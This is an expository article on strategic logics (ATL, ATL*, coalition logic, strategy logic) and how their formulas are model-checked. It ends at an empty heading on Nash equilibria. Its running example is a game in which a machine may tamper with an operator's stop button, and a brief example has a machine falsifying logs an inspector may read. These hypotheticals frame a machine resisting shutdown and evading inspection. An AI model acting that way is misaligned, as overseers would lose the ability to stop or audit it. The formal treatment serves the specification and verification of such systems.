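# Strategic Logics for Specifying Multi-Agent and Adversarial AI Behavior

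## What does it mean to guarantee an outcome?

Strategic logics are formal languages for stating what an agent, or a group of agents acting together, can bring about no matter what the other agents do. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a program, a robot, a person, or the surroundings in which a program runs. Computer scientists and logicians have developed these languages since the late 1990s, chiefly to specify and check systems with several independent parts. The best known is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, Najib (2026) counts ATL and its extension ATL* among the most widely used formalisms for reasoning about multi-agent systems.

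A guarantee in this sense is weaker than a prediction and stronger than a possibility. A small game illustrates the difference. An operator O supervises a machine M. At each step, O either presses a stop button or waits, while M simultaneously either works or begins to tamper with the button. If O presses, the machine stops. If O waits while M works, nothing changes. If O waits while M tampers, O can still stop the machine by pressing the button at the next step, but if O waits again, harm follows.

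Suppose that the machine is running normally. No harm will occur at the next step, because every combination of choices leads to a harmless state. Harm can occur later, if M tampers and O waits twice. O can ensure that harm never occurs, whatever M does, by waiting while M works and pressing as soon as the tampering shows. Older temporal logics express the first two claims well, and strategic logics were developed to express the third.

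### Time, paths and model checking

A state is a snapshot of the whole system at one moment. A proposition is a basic statement, such as "harm", that is either true or false in each state. A path is an infinite sequence of states in which the system can move from each state to the next in one step. For example, if the machine runs for two steps, tampers, and is then caught for good, the path is run, run, tampering, caught, caught, and so on. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) as a language for requirements on paths, and every logic discussed below uses its operators.

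- X means "at the next step". X run is true at the start of this path, because the second state is "run".
- F means "eventually". F caught is true, because "caught" comes up at the fourth state.
- G means "always". G ¬harm is true (¬ is "not"), because no state on the path is "harm".
- U means "until". (¬caught) U tampering is true, because the machine is not yet caught at any point before the tampering begins. "Until" also requires that the second part really comes about, so the same formula is false on a path where M works forever.

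Model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether a model of a system satisfies a formula. *Module Checking of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga and Murano, 2015) describes the steps as writing the system's structure as a mathematical model, writing the desired property as a formula, and checking whether the model satisfies the formula. Model checking covers every run of the system, whereas testing samples only some. Full coverage is possible even though there are infinitely many paths, because a finite model has only finitely many states to examine. The result holds for the model, and applies to the real system only as far as the model represents it accurately.

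### Closed and open systems

LTL cannot express that something is merely possible. Branching-time logics, of which computation tree logic (CTL) is the standard example, add two path quantifiers, ∀ ("on all paths") and ∃ ("on some path"). At "run" in the stop-button game, both ∀X ¬harm and ∃F harm are true. These quantifiers work well for a closed system, whose behaviour depends only on its own state, but they can mislead when the system is open, meaning that its behaviour also depends on its environment's choices.

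*Module Checking*, by Kupferman and Vardi, compares two drink machines. The first, a closed system, boils water, chooses coffee or tea internally, and serves it. The second, an open system, boils water and lets the customer choose. Both have the same tree of possible executions. The property "it is always possible that the machine will eventually serve tea" holds for the closed machine but fails for the open one, since every customer might want coffee. A CTL model checker reports that the property holds for both, because the tree does not record who makes each choice.

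The stop-button game has the same property. In a modified version, once tampering has begun, M's choice decides between "caught" and "harm", and O's button does nothing. O could prevent harm from the state "tampering" in the original game but can't in the modified one. Both games have the same states and the same possible steps between them, so every CTL formula, being built from ∀ and ∃, has the same truth value in both. CTL therefore can't express O's ability to prevent harm.

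The problem arises when a requirement says that something is possible. If a requirement says only that a property holds on every path, it does not matter who chose the path, and Kupferman and Vardi note that for linear-time requirements the two kinds of system need no separate treatment.

In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, the work that introduced ATL, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman discuss a real specification for Gigamax, a multiprocessor computer with a protocol that keeps the processors' copies of memory consistent. Researchers had verified the protocol with the model checker SMV. One requirement was that no processor *a* should ever be permanently shut out of a memory cell. The CTL formula for this requirement says that from every reachable state, there is some path on which *a* eventually reads and some path on which *a* eventually writes. That formula is true even if *a* can read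 only when another processor releases the cell and that processor is free never to release it, because there is still a path on which it does. Alur and colleagues call this collaborative possibility: all the processors could cooperate so that *a* gets access. The designers wanted adversarial possibility, which means that *a* can get access no matter what the others do. Replacing "on some path" with "on all paths" would be too strong, since it would require *a* to read even on paths where *a* never tries to.

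ATL adds a quantifier that names the agents, written ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where the coalition A is any set of agents acting together. The older quantifiers are its two extremes, with ∃ corresponding to the coalition of all agents and ∀ to the empty coalition. Most of the interesting cases lie between these. Jamroga and Murano give an example with a cleaning robot in the first of two cubicles and a controller who opens and closes the gate between the cubicles. Together they can get the second cubicle cleaned. The robot cannot do this alone, because the controller may keep the gate shut. Yet either can ensure alone that the second cubicle stays dirty, the controller by never opening the gate and the robot by never moving.

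Alur and colleagues point out that if a component can reach a goal whatever its environment does, it can still reach that goal as part of a larger system. The mere existence of a path to the goal does not guarantee this, because the other components may block that path.

### The concurrent game structure

To make "can, whatever the others do" precise, the model has to record who chooses what, and the next state has to depend on the combination of actions. Such a model is called a concurrent game structure. Giving each agent its own list of states that it can bring about would not be enough. As Pauly (2002) explains in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, if agent 1 can bring about one state and agent 2 another, the lists leave open what happens when both act at once. Goranko (2024), in *Logic-based specification and verification of multi-agent systems*, gives a version of the concurrent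 game structure with these components, filled in here for the stop-button game.

- A finite set of agents: O and M.
- A set of states: "run", "tampering", "stopped early", "caught" and "harm".
- A set of actions: press and wait for O, work and tamper for M.
- A function that assigns to each agent, in each state, a non-empty set of available actions. In this game both agents have both their actions everywhere, though in some states the choice makes no difference.
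- A transition function that takes a state and one available action for each agent, and returns exactly one next state.
- A set of propositions, with a labelling that fixes which of them are true in which state. Each state of the game has a proposition of the same name, true only there. One more, "stopped", is true in both "stopped early" and "caught".

The transition function is the heart of the model:

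| Current state | O presses (M does either) | O waits, M works | O waits, M tampers |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | stopped early | run | tampering |
| tampering | caught | harm | harm |
| stopped early | stopped early | stopped early | stopped early |
| caught | caught | caught | caught |
| harm | harm | harm | harm |

The last three states are final. Since paths are infinite, "final" means that every combination of actions leads back to the same state.

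Turn-based games are a special case in which only one agent has a real choice in each state. Alur and colleagues model a railway crossing this way. The train stays away or requests entry, and the gate controller grants, denies or delays the request. If the request is granted, the train then enters or gives up its permission.

When agents move at the same moment, what one of them can guarantee can depend on whether it can react to the other within the step. In another example from Alur and colleagues, a process sets a variable x while its environment sets a variable y. In one version the environment picks y independently; in the other it may let y depend on the value that x is about to take. Exactly the same paths are possible in both versions, but the environment can force x and y to stay equal forever only in the second. In the stop-button game, the choices are independent. O commits to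 press or wait without seeing M's choice for that step, so O can rule out the state "tampering" altogether only by pressing at once. An operator fast enough to press in the same step in which M turns to tampering could let the machine work indefinitely and still prevent that state.

### Strategies, memory and outcomes

A strategy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in every situation. Formally, a strategy with perfect recall is a function from finite sequences of states (the history so far) to actions available in the last state. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. A coalition's joint strategy consists of one strategy for each member. These definitions assume that agents can see which state they are in, but a later section drops this assumption.

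The outcomes of a coalition's joint strategy from a given state are all the paths from that state on which the members follow the strategy and all other agents take any available action at each step. The coalition can guarantee a property from that state if it has a joint strategy for which the property holds on every outcome.

O's memoryless strategies in the stop-button game differ only in what O does in "run" and in "tampering". If O presses in "run", the only outcome is that the machine stops early and stays stopped. If O waits in "run" and presses in "tampering", the outcomes are the path on which M works forever and every path on which M works for some number of steps, tampers, and is caught. None of these outcomes contains "harm". If O waits in both states, some outcomes do end in harm. O can guarantee G ¬harm because this requires only one strategy that avoids harm in every outcome.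 O has this ability whether or not it uses it, so an operator who falls asleep in front of the button still had it. O cannot guarantee F caught, because M may never tamper.

For goals that use a single temporal operator, as in ATL, memoryless strategies suffice. Combined goals can require memory. Suppose O wants the machine to get one more step and then stop, written as X ¬stopped ∧ F stopped (∧ is "and"). A memoryless O who presses in "run" stops the machine too soon, and one who waits in "run" will wait there forever if M keeps working. An O who remembers having waited once can press the next time and succeed, whether M has worked or tampered in between.

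Najib gives a less artificial case. Two warehouse robots carry pallets from a left and a right loading bay, and a delivery succeeds only if both choose the same bay and the aisle is clear. If they disagree, or if other traffic blocks the aisle, they pass through a recovery state, after which the aisle is always clear for the next attempt. The robots must serve each bay infinitely often (GF for each bay, "always eventually"). A memoryless plan fixes one pair of choices for ordinary attempts and one for attempts after recovery. If the ordinary pair agrees on a bay, the environment can keep the aisle clear so that the robots serve only that bay. If the ordinary pair disagrees, every delivery has to come after recovery, where the fixed pair again serves at most one bay. The robots can serve both bays if they have one bit of memory to record which bay they served last.

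### Older forms of the question

The question is much older than strategic logics. In *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games*, Thomas (2008) quotes a problem that the logician Alonzo Church posed at Cornell University in 1957, which is to find a circuit that satisfies a requirement expressed in a suitable logic, or determine that none exists. The circuit must satisfy the requirement for every possible stream of inputs and produce its outputs as the inputs arrive.

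In 1969, as Finkbeiner recounts in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem by treating it as a game. In each round the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs, and the system wins if the resulting infinite sequence meets the requirement. A winning strategy for the system defines the circuit. Finkbeiner's running example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between two clients. It must answer each request with a grant, at once or later, and never give two grants at the same time. One correct solution ignores the requests and alternates grants between the clients. It is guaranteed to satisfy the formula, but not any other requirement the designer may have had in mind.

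Control engineers came to the question separately. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied a supervisor that must keep a process within legal behaviour. The supervisor can disable some events, which they called controllable, but not others. Disabling every controllable event is often a trivial solution, so they looked for the supervisor that forbids as little as possible. In the stop-button game, pressing at once is the trivial solution, and waiting until the tampering shows is more permissive. The early reception was poor. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall an anonymous reviewer who said that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

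Alur and colleagues list program synthesis and supervisory control among four earlier problems of the same kind. Another is Kupferman and Vardi's module checking, which requires a formula to hold however the environment restricts its own choices. In each case, researchers had kept the existing temporal formulas and changed the conditions under which a system satisfies them. ATL instead puts the strategic claim into the formula. Finkbeiner describes the practical gain as needing a new formula, rather than a new algorithm, for each new variant of the question. Jamroga and Murano report that module checking has been shown not to be a special case of ATL, although many researchers had thought for years that it was. In module checking, the environment commits to its restrictions irrevocably, and it may leave several options open at once, which a strategy in ATL does not allow.

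Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman presented ATL at a conference in 1997 and published the full version in 2002. According to *Tableau-based decision procedures for logics of strategic ability in multi-agent systems* (2008), the formulas stayed the same, but concurrent game structures replaced an earlier, less general kind of model.

In the same years, Marc Pauly developed coalition logic, starting instead from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions (Pauly 1999, *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*). Social choice theory already called a group "effective" for a set of outcomes if the group could force the result into that set. Coalition logic describes this power over one round of play. Goranko describes it as essentially the part of ATL that uses only X, and illustrates it with two robots pushing a trolley along a track. In certain positions, neither robot alone can ensure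 that the trolley reaches the goal at the next step, but the two can ensure it by pushing together.

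## How is the power of a group written and checked?

### One step of play

Coalition logic extends propositional logic with a way to express that a coalition A can make any given formula φ true at the next step. Pauly wrote this as [A]φ; in ATL notation it is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ. The formula is true in a state if A has a joint action (one available action for each member) that makes φ true in the next state whatever the other agents do.

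In the state "run" of the stop-button game, ⟨⟨O⟩⟩X stopped is true because O can press. The nested formula ⟨⟨O⟩⟩X ⟨⟨O⟩⟩X stopped means that O can reach, in one step, a state from which O can stop the machine in the next step. This is also true in "run", because O can wait once and then press, whatever M does in between. Nesting covers any fixed number of steps, but it cannot express that harm never occurs.

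Pauly gave axioms for this logic, which Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, restate. Besides the laws of propositional logic there are five, where N is the coalition of all agents and ∅ the empty one:

- Liveness: ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩X false. No coalition can force a contradiction.
- Safety: ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X true. Every coalition always has some joint action, so play never gets stuck.
- Monotonicity: ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X (φ ∧ ψ) → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ. Whoever can force two things at once can force either of them.
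- Superadditivity: (⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ ∧ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X ψ) → ⟨⟨A ∪ B⟩⟩X (φ ∧ ψ), provided that A and B have no member in common. Disjoint groups can combine their powers.
- Maximality: ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬φ → ⟨⟨N⟩⟩X φ. If φ is possible at the next step at all, all agents together can bring it about.

Superadditivity is the axiom that makes this a logic of groups. Li and Ju illustrate the idea with Adam and Bob, who are trapped with two gas masks in a laboratory where toxic gas is about to leak. Each can ensure his own survival by putting on a mask, so together they can ensure that both survive. In the stop-button game, O can ensure by waiting that the machine has not stopped at the next step, and M can ensure by working that no tampering has begun. Together they can ensure that the next state is "run", which neither can do alone.

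The two groups must be disjoint because one agent cannot take two actions at once. In "run", O can force "stopped" by pressing or "not stopped" by waiting, but it cannot force both.

Superadditivity and liveness also imply that a group A and the remaining agents cannot force contradictory outcomes. If A could force φ and the remaining agents could force ¬φ, then all the agents together could force φ ∧ ¬φ, which contradicts liveness.

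Pauly proved the axioms complete, meaning that every formula true in all states of all such games follows from them by two simple rules of inference. His proof used effectivity functions, which list, for each coalition, the sets of states it can force the next state to be in. It assumed that every list satisfying conditions parallel to the axioms comes from some game. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini showed in *Strategic games and truly playable effectivity functions* that this can fail when there are infinitely many states. The error does not change the logic, because the corrected conditions make exactly the same formulas valid, as Li and Ju note in *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024).

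### Weaker coalition logics

Suppose the laboratory has only one mask. Adam can still put it on, and so can Bob, but they cannot both do so. Each can ensure his own survival, but together they cannot ensure that both survive, so superadditivity fails. A concurrent game structure cannot represent this directly, because it assigns a next state to every combination of individually available actions.

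Li and Ju call this assumption the independence of agents, and they question two others. Seriality means that every coalition always has an available joint action, but players have none once a game of rock-paper-scissors is over. Determinism means that the actions of all agents together determine a single next state, but a vase on a tilted table may or may not fall. Their minimal coalition logic drops all three assumptions. It keeps liveness and the principle that a coalition never loses power by gaining members.

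Keeping or dropping each assumption separately gives eight logics, and Li and Ju found complete axioms for all of them. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers* (2026) reports that this family now has counterparts in the language of ATL. *The Lattice of Coalition Logics between MCL and CL* (2026) studies the wider range of logics between the minimal logic and the classical one.

Modellers usually keep the standard assumptions and adjust the model. They let a final state lead back to itself, as in the stop-button game, and Li and Ju concede that this seems harmless. They restore determinism by treating chance as the choice of an extra agent, "nature". Li and Ju find this strained in some cases, such as when a vase breaks after someone throws it out of a window. But adding nature does not change what the ordinary agents can guarantee, since they must succeed on every possible outcome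 either way.

Conflicting actions are harder to accommodate. A modeller can replace "sit on the only chair" with "try to sit", which two people can do at the same time. Li and Ju object that every joint action then counts as available, so the model no longer represents the fact that the two cannot both sit. They also object that the result of two simultaneous attempts is uncertain. The problem does not arise when a system's components, such as O and M, can always issue their commands independently.

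### ATL and ATL*

ATL extends the one-step claim to whole paths. Its formulas are built from propositions using ¬, ∨ and the three strategic forms ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ). "Eventually φ", written F φ, doesn't need a separate form because it is short for "true U φ". Alur and colleagues count a strategic form as true in a state if A has a joint strategy that makes its temporal part hold on every outcome from that state.

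Since φ and ψ can contain strategic claims, ATL can describe how power shifts between players during play. In the stop-button game, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (tampering → ⟨⟨O⟩⟩X caught) means that on every path, whenever tampering occurs, O can catch the machine at the next step. Alur and colleagues give a longer example for their railway crossing: ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (out → ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F (request ∧ ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩F grant ∧ ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G ¬grant)). Whenever the train is outside the gate, it can reach a state where it is requesting entry and the controller can either eventually grant permission or withhold it forever. The two claims about the controller are compatible because the controller can use a different strategy for each.

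In ATL, every temporal operator must directly follow a strategic quantifier. ATL* removes this restriction. It distinguishes state formulas, which are true or false in a state, from path formulas, which are true or false on a path. Path formulas combine state formulas freely with ¬, ∨, X and U, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is a state formula for any path formula ψ. A single strategy must achieve all of ψ. The goal from the previous section, to let the machine run one more step and then stop it, is written ⟨⟨O⟩⟩(X ¬stopped ∧ F stopped).

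ATL* can also make a guarantee depend on an assumption about the other agents. The formula ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F in-gate is false because the controller can reject every request, so the train cannot ensure that it enters the gate. Alur and colleagues therefore consider a fair controller, which grants requests infinitely often if they are made infinitely often. The formula ⟨⟨train⟩⟩((GF request → GF grant) → F in-gate) includes this assumption and is true, because the train can keep asking until the controller grants permission, and then enter.

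The exact wording of the assumption matters. A weaker version requires only that the controller grant something if a request stands without interruption. The controller can satisfy this and still keep the train out by denying each request immediately, so that no request stands for long.

### When neither side can force the result

If A can force φ, the other agents cannot force ¬φ. The converse does not hold, because there are games in which A cannot force φ and the others cannot force ¬φ either. Matching pennies is an example. Two players each put down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 cannot force a match, because player 2 may choose the other side, and player 2 cannot force a mismatch, because player 1 may choose the same side. Both ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X match and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X ¬match are therefore false. Similarly, if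 an inspector has time to read only one of two logs and a machine can falsify only one of them, the inspector cannot guarantee catching the machine and the machine cannot guarantee escaping.

If ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is false, then every strategy of A fails against some behaviour of the others, but the others may have no single strategy that defeats every strategy of A.

Alur and colleagues distinguish the two claims with a dual operator. The formula ⟦A⟧ψ abbreviates ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬ψ and means that A cannot avoid ψ. (Pauly's [A]φ looks similar but expresses an ability.) If A can enforce ψ, the remaining agents cannot avoid it. The converse fails in matching pennies, where player 2 cannot avoid a match, so ⟦2⟧X match is true, but player 1 cannot enforce one.

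The dual is useful for dividing responsibility among components. The formula ⟦a⟧G φ means that agent a cannot violate φ on its own. Alur and colleagues point out that this must be true of every component for φ to hold throughout all runs of the system, but that it is not sufficient. In the stop-button game, for example, ⟦M⟧G ¬harm is true in "run" because O can always press in time, and ⟦O⟧G ¬harm is true there because M may never tamper. But M and O can still cause harm together.

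Turn-based games do not have this gap, because either A can enforce ψ or the others can enforce ¬ψ, a property called determinacy. Simultaneous moves can create the gap but do not always do so. In the stop-button game, for any set of states, either O can force the next state into the set or M can force it outside, because pressing has the same effect whatever M does. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) studies what coalitions cannot do as a subject in its own right, building on the one-step semantics of coalition logic.

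### Checking an ATL formula

The algorithm of Alur and colleagues starts with the innermost subformulas and computes the set of states in which each subformula is true. The model specifies where each proposition is true, and the connectives correspond to set operations, such as complement for ¬. The strategic operators require one further operation, the controllable predecessor. For a coalition A and a set of states Z, Pre(A, Z) is the set of states in which A has a joint action that leads into Z whatever the others do. If Z is the set of states satisfying φ, then Pre(A, Z) is the set of states satisfying ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ.

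In a turn-based model, this operation selects each state where a member of A moves and at least one successor is in Z, or where an outsider moves and all successors are in Z.

For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ the algorithm starts with the set Z₀ of all states satisfying φ, and then repeatedly removes the states from which A cannot be sure of staying in the set:

Zᵢ₊₁ = Z₀ ∩ Pre(A, Zᵢ)

The set Zᵢ contains the states from which A can keep φ true now and for the next i steps. Since there are finitely many states and the sets can only shrink, repeating the operation eventually leaves the set unchanged, and this set is called a fixed point. From any state in it, A has an action that keeps play in the set, so A can keep φ true forever.

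The following runs use the stop-button game. Recall that "stopped" is true in both "stopped early" and "caught".

| | O alone: G ¬(harm ∨ stopped early) | O alone: G ¬(harm ∨ stopped) | O and M: G ¬(harm ∨ stopped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₀ | run, tampering, caught | run, tampering | run, tampering |
| Z₁ | run, tampering, caught | run | run |
| Z₂ | unchanged | empty | run |

When the goal is to avoid both harm and an early stop, the set is stable from the start. In "run", O can wait, and the next state is "run" or "tampering". In "tampering", O can press, which leads to "caught", and "caught" leads only to itself. These states are all in the set, so O can enforce the goal from "run".

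The second column adds the requirement that the machine never stops. The state "tampering" drops out in the first round, because pressing leads to "caught" and waiting leads to "harm". "Run" remains after that round, since O can wait and stay within {run, tampering}. It drops out in the next round, because if O waits, M may tamper, and if O presses, the machine stops. No states are left, so O alone cannot keep the machine both harmless and running.

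O and M together can keep the system in "run". The first round also removes "tampering" from their set, but from "run" they can choose "wait" and "work", which leads back to "run", so the set {run} is stable.

For "until" and "eventually", the algorithm starts from the goal and adds states. To evaluate ⟨⟨O⟩⟩F caught, it begins with {caught} and adds "tampering", from which O can reach "caught" by pressing. It does not add "run", because M may keep working if O waits. The result is {tampering, caught}, which confirms that O cannot guarantee a catch from "run". When O and M act together, the algorithm also adds "run" in the next round, because M can tamper while O waits.

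These computations also produce strategies. For a G goal, the strategy assigns each state in the final set an action that keeps play in the set. For an F goal, it assigns each state the action that justified adding that state to the set, since this action brings play closer to the goal. The assigned action depends only on the current state, so memoryless strategies suffice for ATL.

The procedure has the same structure as the older one for CTL, with Pre in place of the ordinary predecessor, so Alur and colleagues could adapt existing CTL methods with few changes. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the explicit model.

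The shrinking computation finds the largest set that satisfies its equation, and the growing computation finds the smallest. The alternating-time μ-calculus has an operator for each, ν for greatest fixed points and μ for least ones, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ becomes νZ.(φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X Z) and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ becomes μZ.(φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X Z). Hausmann, Humml and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames*, built a model checker for the whole logic, which contains ATL*. Checking nested fixed points can mean answering the same one-step question many times, so their tool can compute in advance which sets each coalition can force from each state, and then look the answers up.

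### Checking an ATL* formula

In ATL*, the right action may depend on what has already happened, so sets of game states are not enough. *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a procedure for concurrent game structures that adds a record of progress towards the goal to each state. As before, the procedure works from the inside out. By the time it reaches ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, it has replaced any strategic claims inside ψ with new propositions, so ψ is an ordinary LTL formula.

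The procedure then translates ψ into a deterministic parity automaton. An automaton is a device with finitely many internal states that reads a path one state at a time and changes its internal state according to the propositions it reads. It is deterministic if each change is fully fixed. This is important in a game, since a device that had to guess how the path will continue could be wrong about what the opponents will do. In a parity automaton, each internal state carries a number, called its priority. The automaton accepts an infinite path if the smallest priority that comes up infinitely often is even. (Some authors use the largest instead.)

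The fairness condition GF request → GF grant needs only three priorities. The automaton can use 0 when it has just read a grant, 1 when it has read a request without a grant, and 2 when it has read neither. If grants recur forever, the smallest recurring priority is 0 and the automaton accepts. If requests recur but grants do not, the smallest is 1 and the automaton rejects. If both eventually stop, the smallest is 2 and the automaton accepts, because the condition holds trivially when requests stop.

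The next step combines the automaton with the model to form a parity game, in which two players, the coalition and its opponents, move along a graph forever. Each position pairs a state of the model with a state of the automaton and takes the automaton state's priority. In each step of play, the coalition chooses its joint action first, and the opponents then choose theirs, which determines the next position. The coalition wins if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. An algorithm for parity games computes the positions from which the coalition can win, and these determine the states in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true.

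The opponents in the combined game see the coalition's action before they respond, although in the original game everyone moves at once. This does not change whether ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ holds, since the formula already requires a strategy that succeeds against every response. But the opponents can win the combined game without having a winning strategy in the original one, as in matching pennies, where a player who sees the other's move first can always win.

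The goal X ¬stopped ∧ F stopped shows how the automaton supplies memory. For paths that start in "run", four internal states are enough: "first", "waiting", "done" and "failed". The automaton is in "first" after reading the initial state. If the machine has stopped at the next step, the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there. Otherwise it moves to "waiting". From "waiting", it moves to "done" when it reads "stopped", and stays there. "Done" has priority 0 and the others have priority 1, so the automaton accepts exactly the paths on which it reaches "done".

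In the combined game, "run" appears in two positions. At (run, first), O must wait, because pressing leads to "failed". The next position is (run, waiting) or (tampering, waiting), depending on M, and O can press from either position to reach "done". O therefore wins with a rule that depends only on the current position. This rule corresponds to the earlier strategy in the original game of waiting once and then pressing.

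Alur and colleagues originally checked ATL* with automata that read whole trees of possible paths to test whether some tree corresponds to a strategy of A and satisfies ψ on every branch. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli credit the reduction to parity games to de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar. Translating ψ into an automaton is a main source of difficulty in both methods, because the automaton can be far larger than the formula.

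## What does strategy logic add?

### What ATL cannot say

An ATL formula can express that a strategy exists, but it cannot name the strategy and refer to it again. Some ordinary requirements need such a reference. For example, a designer may want a single program that avoids collisions when two robots both run it. The formula ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩G ¬collision is true if the robots have any pair of strategies that avoids collisions, even if the two strategies differ.

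The same difficulty arises when one strategy has to serve two goals. In the state "run" of the stop-button game, ⟨⟨O,M⟩⟩G run and ⟨⟨O,M⟩⟩F (stopped early) are both true, but no single strategy of O is compatible with both outcomes. For the machine to run forever, O must wait after every history that consists only of "run", and for it to stop early, O must press after one of those histories. In *Strategy Logic*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman give the general form of the claim that one strategy serves two goals, which ATL* cannot express: player 1 has one strategy that keeps p true forever if player 2 replies in one way, and keeps q true forever if player 2 replies in another.

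In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. To state this directly, a formula must fix the other agents' strategies while varying one agent's, and ATL has no way to fix a strategy.

Nesting the quantifiers does not help, because in ATL every new strategic quantifier releases all agents from the strategies chosen before. Suppose a designer wants O to have a way of supervising that rules out harm and still lets a well-behaved M run forever. Waiting in "run" and pressing in "tampering" is such a way. A first attempt to write the requirement is

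⟨⟨O⟩⟩(G ¬harm ∧ ⟨⟨M⟩⟩G run).

This is false in "run". At the inner quantifier O is free again and may press, so M cannot ensure that the machine keeps running. A second attempt puts O into the inner coalition:

⟨⟨O⟩⟩(G ¬harm ∧ ⟨⟨O,M⟩⟩G run).

The formula is true, but for the wrong reason. O may prevent harm with one strategy, such as pressing at once, and then switch to another that lets the machine run. The formula is therefore also true in the modified game from the first section, where the button does nothing once tampering has begun. In that game, O can rule out harm only by pressing at once, so no strategy meets the designer's requirement.

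Forgetting the earlier strategy is sometimes correct. The formula ⟨⟨O,M⟩⟩G (run ∧ ⟨⟨O⟩⟩X stopped) states that the machine can run forever while O can always stop it. The inner claim is true only if O can abandon its strategy of waiting.

One remedy keeps the form of ATL but changes what its quantifiers mean. *ATLsc with partial observation* (2015) explains that in ATL with strategy contexts, a quantifier gives new strategies to some players while the others keep their current ones. *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts* (2025) describes a separate operator that deletes players' current strategies when the formula should no longer hold them to those strategies. Under this reading, the first attempt above is true in the original game and false in the modified one, as the designer intended. However, two agents still cannot share a strategy.

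### Naming strategies

Strategy logic (SL) solves all these problems by using variables for strategies. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, build it from LTL by adding three constructs:

- ∃x φ: there is a strategy x for which φ is true.
- ∀x φ: φ is true for every strategy x.
- (a,x) φ: φ is true when agent a follows strategy x. This is called binding a to x.

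(They write the quantifiers as ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ and x. The symbols ∃x and ∀x are easier to tell apart from ATL's coalitions.) The ATL formula ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G ¬harm becomes

∃x ∀y (O,x)(M,y) G ¬harm.

There is a strategy x such that, for every strategy y, if O follows x and M follows y, harm never occurs. The ∀y makes explicit the worst-case reading that ATL builds into its quantifier.

The truth of a formula depends on the model, the current state and an assignment of strategies to some of the variables and agents. The formula ∃x φ is true if φ is true for some strategy assigned to x; ∀x φ is true if φ is true for every such strategy. The formula (a,x) φ is true if φ is true after agent a is given the strategy currently assigned to x, replacing any strategy a already had.

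Temporal operators can be evaluated only when the table has an entry for every agent. The table then determines exactly one path, along which X and U work as in LTL. As evaluation moves along this path, each strategy in the table is replaced by its continuation from the current point. If f is a strategy and h is the history so far, the new strategy responds to a continuation h′ as f responds to h followed by h′.

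Nothing in this definition ties a strategy to an owner, so any two agents with the same actions can share one. The two robots have a common program that avoids collisions, whatever a third agent c does, if

∃x ∀z (a,x)(b,x)(c,z) G ¬collision.

The supervision requirement uses x in two places:

∃x (∀y (O,x)(M,y) G ¬harm ∧ ∃z (O,x)(M,z) G run).

A single strategy for O must now prevent harm whatever strategy M uses, and also allow M to run forever with at least one strategy. The formula is true in the original stop-button game and false in the modified one.

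An agent can also change its strategy during play. In the formula ∃x ∃y (O,x)(M,y) G (run ∧ ∃z (O,z) X stopped), the inner binding switches O from x to z, while M continues with y. SL replaces only the strategies that the formula rebinds, whereas a nested ATL quantifier discards every agent's earlier strategy.

### Two versions of the logic

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced strategy logic in 2007 for games with two players who take turns. They wanted an extension of ATL* that could express Nash equilibria, as they recall in *A Look Back at Strategy Logic* (2026), written when the paper received a Test-of-Time Award. Their version has separate variables for the two players. Ψ(x, y) means that the single path on which player 1 follows x and player 2 follows y satisfies Ψ. This is enough to restrict the opponent to sensible behaviour. For instance,

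∃x₁ ∀y₁ ((∀x₂ Φ₂(x₂, y₁)) → Φ₁(x₁, y₁))

states that player 1 can achieve Φ₁ against every strategy with which player 2 is sure of achieving Φ₂.

Mogavero, Murano and Vardi extended the logic in 2010 to any number of agents who move at the same time, and later developed it with Giuseppe Perelli. Mogavero and colleagues also objected that in the original, two players could not share a strategy, and a player could not change strategy during play without forcing the other to change too. Without sharing, the original logic cannot describe the strategy-stealing argument, mentioned in *A Decidable Fragment of Strategy Logic* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2012), in which the first player in a game such as Hex borrows the winning strategy that the second player supposedly has.

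Chatterjee and colleagues still defend restricting their version of strategy logic to turn-based games. Strategies in both versions are deterministic, and they argue that such strategies miss the point of simultaneous moves. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who knows the opponent's deterministic strategy can beat it. Mogavero and colleagues accordingly find that their version of the game has no Nash equilibrium, although one exists if players choose at random. The objection has little force for worst-case guarantees, because any randomised strategy that succeeds in every possible case can be replaced by a deterministic one that does too, but it is serious for equilibria in games where agents gain by being unpredictable.

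### The formula for a Nash equilibrium

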